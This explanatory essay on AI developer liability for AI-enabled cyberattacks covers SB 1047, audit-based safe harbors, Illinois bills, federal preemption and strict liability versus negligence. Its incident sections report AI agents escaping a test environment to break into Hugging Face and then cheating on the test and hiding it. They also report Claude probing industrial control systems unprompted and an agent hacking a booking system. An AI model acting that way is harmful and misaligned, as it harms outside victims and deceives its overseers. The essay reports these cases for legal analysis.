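These limits protected open-weight developers less than supporters sometimes implied. A criminal can remove a model's refusals for far less than the $10 million threshold, and so would not become the legal developer. The duty to take reasonable care over derivatives also had no exception for copies outside the developer's control. The original developer's best defense was the odd definition of a derivative, which arguably excluded cheap retraining.

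Andreessen Horowitz overstated the threat to startups, though. On August 2, before the final amendments, when the bill still had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, the firm warned that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But it was counting each model's entire training, while the bill applied that figure to the extra training of a model that was already covered. The firm also argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI startups had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to spending on computing for one model.

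### What the companies wrote about SB 1047

Not all the companies that opposed SB 1047 opposed liability. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener that Congress, not California, should regulate the most powerful models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument in a letter to Newsom. It called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and warned of a "patchwork of regulations", but did not mention liability. Someone could agree with both letters and still favor a federal law that made developers liable.

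Meta and Google raised objections more relevant to liability. Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models, objected that releasing open models would expose developers to an unacceptable legal risk. Google complained that parts of the bill were technically infeasible and would punish developers that had acted responsibly. Google's complaint was more persuasive against the early drafts, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, than against the final text, which required reasonable care.

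Andreessen Horowitz objected to both state regulation and liability. It argued that state regulation through the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce and applied to developers with no connection to California. On liability, it objected to the Attorney General's penalties and to a requirement that developers certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. The firm argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents useless. It also called the bill unnecessary because large cyberattacks are already crimes, but that does not answer the supporters' main point that the criminals often escape.

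### How ordinary software companies avoid paying

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's expansion of liability "a deeply troubling and fundamental departure" from the way America has regulated software. Software companies indeed rarely pay when hackers exploit a flaw in their products, and there are two main reasons.

The first is the license, in which a customer usually agrees that the program comes without a warranty and that the vendor will owe little, often no more than the customer paid. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited what it owed to single-digit millions. The crash was an accident, not an attack, but vendors rely on the same terms after a breach. The terms do not always protect them. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta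 pursue a claim for gross negligence, a more serious failure than ordinary carelessness.

The second is the economic loss rule, which works differently for customers and strangers. If two companies have a contract, courts usually hold them to it and will not let one sue the other for negligence over purely financial losses that the contract left it to bear. Andreessen Horowitz cited this version of the rule, from the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in Sheen v. Wells Fargo, to show that developers' existing liability was limited. But an electricity company whose attacker used an AI model usually has no contract with the developer, so the license cannot bind it. The obstacle to its claim is the version for strangers, which the court applied to the businesses near Aliso Canyon.

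The rule would protect a developer from most of the losses in an attack on a bank, but from a smaller share of the losses in an attack that destroyed a power station. A legislature that wanted banks to recover their losses from developers would have to say so expressly.

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, proposed a law that would stop software vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and would set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed secure development practices would get a safe harbor. The strategy called for placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, and expressly not on open-source developers whose components others build into commercial products.

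Congress did not pass such a law while Biden was in office. In January 2025 Biden ordered a narrower measure that would have required software companies selling to the government to submit evidence of their security practices. President Trump canceled that plan in June.

Opponents of AI liability can point out that American software became the world's most successful under these rules. Supporters see the same history as a warning because vendors had little financial reason to fix insecure products, and their customers bore the losses from attacks. Software is an imperfect comparison for both sides. When hackers exploit a flaw in a program, the victim has usually chosen that program and could have bought a safer one. The victim of an AI-assisted attack had no say in which model the attacker used, so it could not protect itself through a contract. On the other hand, the vendor's flaw often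 lets the hackers in, while a model may be only one of several tools the attacker could have used.

### Immunity in exchange for an audit

Ball proposes a safe harbor much stronger than the one in Biden's strategy. Developers could join voluntarily, and it would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private auditing bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
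2. A developer chooses one of these bodies and agrees to meet its standards for safety and security.
3. The body audits the developer every year and certifies it if it complies.
4. If a criminal then uses the developer's model to black out a city, the developer is immune from tort claims over the attack.
5. The developer loses this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the auditing body withdraws its protection for breaking the rules.
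6. The commission reviews the auditing bodies periodically and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Victims would give up their claims for ordinary carelessness, in the hope that the audits prevent more attacks than lawsuits would. The scheme gives them no other source of compensation.

Ball's immunity covers only misuse by others. He says a developer should remain liable if, for example, its model escapes from an internal test and harms outsiders, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following year. He also suggests a weaker version that gives full immunity only for incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise, or it could give no protection at all. Under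 this version, victims could still sue over the disasters that SB 1047 addressed.

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to put a similar idea into law. As first proposed, the Attorney General would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and a developer with a certificate from one of them would have had a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Connecticut's legislature has since approved a smaller experiment, a voluntary pilot program for "independent verification organizations" that would assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

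Auditors could end up selling immunity from liability. If developers choose their own auditors and avoid strict ones, the most lenient auditor will attract the most customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

Ball anticipated this. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lax auditor, and criminals use B's model to cause a disaster. The commission can revoke the auditor's license, and both companies then lose their immunity, so each has a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. This is clever, but it works only if the commission is willing to take immunity away from several of the country's largest AI companies at once. The commission would also probably act only after a disaster, and if the revocation did not apply to claims from that disaster, the victims would still get nothing.

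Illinois's new law, SB 315, simply requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 and sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. If a state can require audits, it does not need to offer immunity to persuade developers to accept them.

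### Illinois SB 3444

A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers immunity without requiring an audit. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on each new model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

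The liability shield in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* was narrower than news reports suggested. It applied to "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with "no meaningful human intervention", did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a gang had directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the electricity company could still have sued the developer for negligence. An attack by an AI agent acting on its own would have fallen under the shield.

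The thresholds would also have had the strange effect of protecting developers more when the damage was worse. If a developer's carelessness let an agent do $900 million of damage, the victims could have sued for negligence, but at $1.1 billion they would have had to prove recklessness.

OpenAI testified in favor of the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. His criticism is fair, because the bill let developers write their own protocols and had no one check them.

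In May OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony obtained by Transformer, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the liability safe harbor. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and Cunningham had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never got out of committee. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

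### Federal preemption

Companies that object to fifty sets of state rules want Congress to replace them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. President Trump has supported this, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The order uses federal funding and enforcement against state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. It can pressure legislators who are considering a new liability law, but it cannot abolish existing tort law, so a California judge hearing the electricity company's negligence claim would apply the same rules as before.

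Congress could change those rules, and the effect would depend heavily on the law's wording. A Senate Commerce Committee document on one proposal to stop states from "regulating" AI warned that the Supreme Court has read that word to include product-liability claims and common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. On this reading, a ban that seemed to cover only state agencies and statutes would also stop the family of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car from suing, and could stop victims of a cyberattack from suing.

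Ball has drafted a narrower federal preemption law, described in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would block new state AI laws on certain subjects for three years but leave common law in force, although Ball thinks common law is a poor way to deal with misuse.

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. LawAI, the institute for which Arnold wrote his Senate statement, called an earlier draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but wanted it to override fewer state laws.

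Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The draft would override the same three state laws (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). States would lose power over public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Compensation for victims is not among these subjects, so the electricity company could probably still sue for damages. But its case would be weaker, because it could no longer point to a breach of those state laws or learn what went wrong from the reports they require. Federal reporting rules would make up for this only if victims could see the reports.

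The draft would restrict state courts more directly when someone asks them to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek such an order on grounds of catastrophic risk, and it would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. A state court could perhaps order a developer to pay damages for a blackout, but it could not suspend the model to prevent another.

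The draft's outside evaluators would certify themselves and hold no license that could be revoked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Ball's scheme carries the same risk, but the draft lacks his safeguard against it. At least the draft's audits would not give developers immunity from lawsuits over misuse.

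According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. For victims of a cyberattack, the most useful revision would be a sentence preserving state tort claims.

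## Do models enable such attacks, and which liability rule would prevent them?

Even if Congress preserved every tort claim, the victims of a cyberattack would still have to show that a model contributed to it. Models clearly contributed to several known attacks, although none caused damage on the scale SB 1047 addressed.

### What models did in known attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into only a few of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not estimate the cost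 of the damage, and it published too few technical details for outsiders to check its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

The evidence is better for an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, because outside investigators recovered the hacker's files. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a still-unidentified hacker broke into the utility and 11 Mexican government organizations, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos. Dragos studied more than 350 of the files, and its *AI in the Breach* calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion. The hacker used OpenAI's models to sort the collected data.

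The hacker had asked Claude only to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server connected to the industrial control systems, identified it as important without being prompted, and tried to log in. Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

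Claude used only well-known techniques, so an expert team could have done the same without it. But this hacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude built tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks. The case for blaming the developer is therefore stronger when the attacker is an amateur than when a professional group uses a model to save time. Dragos also cautioned that it had not seen AI disrupt industrial systems in any real attack. A utility that had kept its default passwords would have shared the blame, and many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their networks.

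In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked its agents to mount a cyberattack inside a test environment, and they broke out to find what they needed for it, according to FindLaw. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

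No public estimate of the damage at Hugging Face comes close to $500 million. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law, but Liu reports that the group wants a court order against further break-ins, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain their own agents at around the same time, according to LawAI. Ordinary users can cause such incidents too. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

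No AI-enabled attack is publicly known to have caused $500 million in damage, but hackers with no known help from AI have caused more than that several times. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, cost its owner about $3 billion. A model could therefore contribute to a disaster of this size just by helping more people carry out familiar kinds of attack.

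### How quickly hacking ability spreads

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Exploitation matters more for liability, because finding flaws also helps defenders fix them.

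In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) measured how far downloadable models trailed the best closed ones. If that gap holds, liability that makes a closed developer more careful will keep a given hacking ability from criminals for only about half a year, unless it also affects open-weight developers, many of them Chinese. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. The gap also weakens the excuse that the attacker would have used another model, because when an attacker uses the newest closed model, there may be no open equivalent yet.

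### The water utility under SB 1047

The Monterrey intrusion is a good test of SB 1047's definition of critical harm because a model carried out so much of the attack. The table shows how the text that the California Legislature passed applies to it.

| Part of the definition | Monterrey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A covered model: over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Anthropic does not publish these figures for Claude | Unknown |
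| The model conducted a cyberattack or gave precise instructions for one | Claude wrote the hacking tools and carried out much of the intrusion | Met |
| The model caused or materially enabled the harm | Claude did much of the technical work behind the data theft | Probably met |
| The target was critical infrastructure | The bill counted only systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California | Failed |
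| Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | No reported casualties, and no sign that the hacker reached the control systems | Failed |
| Exclusion for publicly accessible information | The techniques were public, but Claude used them as well as describing them | Probably no defense |
| Exclusion for models that added little to other software | Claude wrote the main software itself | No defense |
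| Exclusion for harm that the developer's release did not enable | The hacker used a commercial model that Anthropic had released | No defense |

If the utility had been in San Diego, the amount of damage would have been the only one of the bill's requirements that was clearly not met. The bill's separate clause on models with limited human oversight would not have applied either, because it required the same amount of damage.

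The bill could still have applied to a near miss in California. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm because a model was "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Claude's unprompted attempt on the control systems arguably fits. The Hugging Face break-in fits better, but OpenAI would have had a different defense, because its agents were taking a test and the duties that applied before a developer used or released a model did not cover use exclusively for "reasonable evaluation". The state would have had to argue that a test the agents could escape was not reasonable, or rely on the more general duty of care that applied before training.

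### The argument for strict liability

Although Calo predicts that courts would require proof of carelessness, he told Axios that existing negligence law can still push developers toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Supporters of strict liability think this pressure will be too weak.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois's immunity bill, argues that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Some dangerous behavior may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, so a court would find no missing precaution and the developer would escape liability, even if it should never have released the model. Weil also argues that causation will be hard to prove. If a developer skipped safety tests, the victim must show that the tests would have revealed the danger and changed what the developer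 did. Strict liability would remove both problems.

Paul Ohm would limit strict liability to the gravest harms. LaCasse mentions serious injuries and deaths, and Liu reports that Ohm also includes damage to critical infrastructure. Under his rule, an electricity company could perhaps recover its own losses. Ohm expects existing law to produce "a lot of confusing case law" about agents and prefers a statute that makes the outcome clear.

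In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence liability against Weil, replying that a court can treat releasing the model as the careless act. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court did something similar in 2014 when it held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that told a jury it could not have controlled its model would risk punitive damages.

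This answers Weil for dangers developers know about, which now include agents that hack outsiders. It is less convincing for a new kind of failure, because the drug precedent depends on what the company knew or should have known. Weil is also right that causation can be hard to prove.

### Misuse and benefits to others

Strict liability for all misuse would cover cases where few people would want the developer to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Weil and others therefore propose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities. But if the ability to attack a power grid autonomously counts, a court would have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code also counts, and then whether finding them in simple code does. Ramakrishnan thinks any sensible line would depend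 on how much risk each capability adds and what justifies releasing it, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

His more important argument concerns benefits that the developer does not receive. Suppose someone asks a model for code that would help a security team but could also help a criminal. A developer that must pay for every crime has a strong reason to refuse, even when most people who ask are honest, because it bears the full cost of the rare attack and earns only a small fee from everyone else. Under negligence, the developer can provide the code when the benefits to all of them justify the risk. For the same reason, negligence protects the release of an open-weight model that helps defenders more than attackers.

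Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to answer a particular request. The subsidy would need to reward the useful answer specifically, and no government could run such a scheme across everything models do.

This argument is persuasive for coding help, but much less so for a model that attacks a hospital from start to finish, since hardly anyone benefits when a developer allows that. A strict rule limited to attacks that the model itself carries out on critical infrastructure would avoid most of Ramakrishnan's examples. However, a legitimate security test can look much like an attack.

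### When a model behaves like a criminal

An advantage of strict liability is that victims do not need to find out what went wrong inside an AI company. Ramakrishnan's proposed "malfunction doctrine" would give them much of this advantage under negligence. If a model does something that would clearly be a crime or other serious wrong by a person, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can similarly infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's software.

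The Hugging Face break-in is close to an ideal case for this doctrine. The Monterrey case is harder because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so its cooperation looks like a malfunction. But people also deceive careful employees, and a single success by a persistent criminal is weaker evidence of a developer's carelessness than an agent that attacks on its own.

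The doctrine alone would not overcome the economic loss rule, so Ramakrishnan also wants courts to recognize a duty to avoid financial harm when a model behaves like a wrongdoer. That duty could help a bank whose systems an AI agent had disabled.

### When the developer cannot pay

A disaster can cost more than the developer is worth. Under strict liability, a developer that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to reduce the damage. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better in this case because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether, so its lawyers can tell the executives that safety spending may save the company.

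Suppose a $4 million precaution would halve a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion attack. It would reduce the expected damage from $10 million to $5 million, so it is worth buying. But the developer can pay only $500 million.

| Rule | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million + $2.5 million = $6.5 million | Skip it |
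| Negligence, if a careless developer pays for any attack | $5 million | $4 million | Take it |
| Negligence, if it pays only for the added risk | $2.5 million | $4 million | Skip it |
| Strict liability with $1 billion of insurance | $10 million | $4 million + $5 million = $9 million | Take it |
| Negligence for the added risk, with $1 billion of insurance | $5 million | $4 million | Take it |

In the second row, negligence works because taking the precaution frees the developer from all liability. This assumes that a careless developer pays for any attack, including one the precaution would not have stopped. Negligence law normally requires a link between the carelessness and the harm. Half of the attacks would have happened even with the precaution, so if the developer pays only for the other half, its expected liability is $2.5 million. The precaution costs $4 million, so the developer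 skips it. Negligence then has no advantage over strict liability, under which the precaution also saves the developer $2.5 million.

Real trials fall somewhere between these assumptions. Courts usually ask whether the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the particular attack. A victim who can show only that the precaution stops half of attacks would lose, because even odds don't meet that standard. A victim with logs showing a request that a better filter would have blocked could win. The case for a negligence rule therefore depends partly on whether victims can get those logs.

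In a larger example from Ramakrishnan, a developer worth $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programs. Negligence can make the advanced program worth its cost to the developer, but not the comprehensive one. With the basic program, the developer's expected liability is at most 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, so its total cost is at most $60 million. A rule that can take only the company's assets therefore cannot make the $200 million program the cheaper choice, even though that program would reduce the expected damage by $1.8 billion compared with the basic one.

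Weil proposes using punitive damages to deal with insolvency. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk while it can still pay. The Monterrey case shows the idea's appeal, since the utility presumably had cleanup costs to sue over and the hacker came close to causing much greater harm. But juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and some disasters may occur without a smaller case first.

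### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the developer in the $4 million example to carry $1 billion of insurance, its premium would reflect the full cost of an attack. Under strict liability, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. The developer would take the precaution, because spending $4 million would save it $5 million. It would also do so under negligence, even if it had to pay only for the risk added by skipping the precaution. Insurance would therefore make the choice between the two rules matter much less for incentives, and under either rule it would provide money for victims with valid claims.

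Requiring insurance would encourage precautions only if insurers could check them and lower premiums for them. If every developer paid the same premium regardless of its safeguards, insurance would remove the incentive to be careful, because the insurer would pay for the attack. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the risk. Many criminals could misuse the same model, so a single weakness could produce claims from hundreds of victims at once. Ramakrishnan argues that models have so many possible misuses that developers would struggle to insure against them all. If the requirement covered only cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, insurers could price it more easily.

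The United States already has a similar system for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, all the operators share the cost, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, where the act caps their liability. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to monitor one another, but there are far fewer leading developers than reactors. Victims or the government would also still bear any losses above the cap.

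### Companies that prefer not to know

Liability may give a selfish developer a reason not to test its models for hacking ability, and insurance would not solve this problem. After an attack, the test records may help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm. If the developer released the model despite bad results, the records may also persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive especially dangerous in AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

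Switching to strict liability would not remove this incentive. Victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used, and juries would still punish a company that had known of the danger. Ramakrishnan points out that an open release leaves the developer with no record of who used the model, so strict liability could reward a company for choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence also tempts developers to release openly, but they have to consider that a jury may find the release careless.

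Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough under either rule, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate. SB 1047 would have done some of this by requiring tests, detailed records and outside audits. If testing is required, a developer cannot protect itself by staying ignorant, and under negligence a careful developer can use the test records in its defense.
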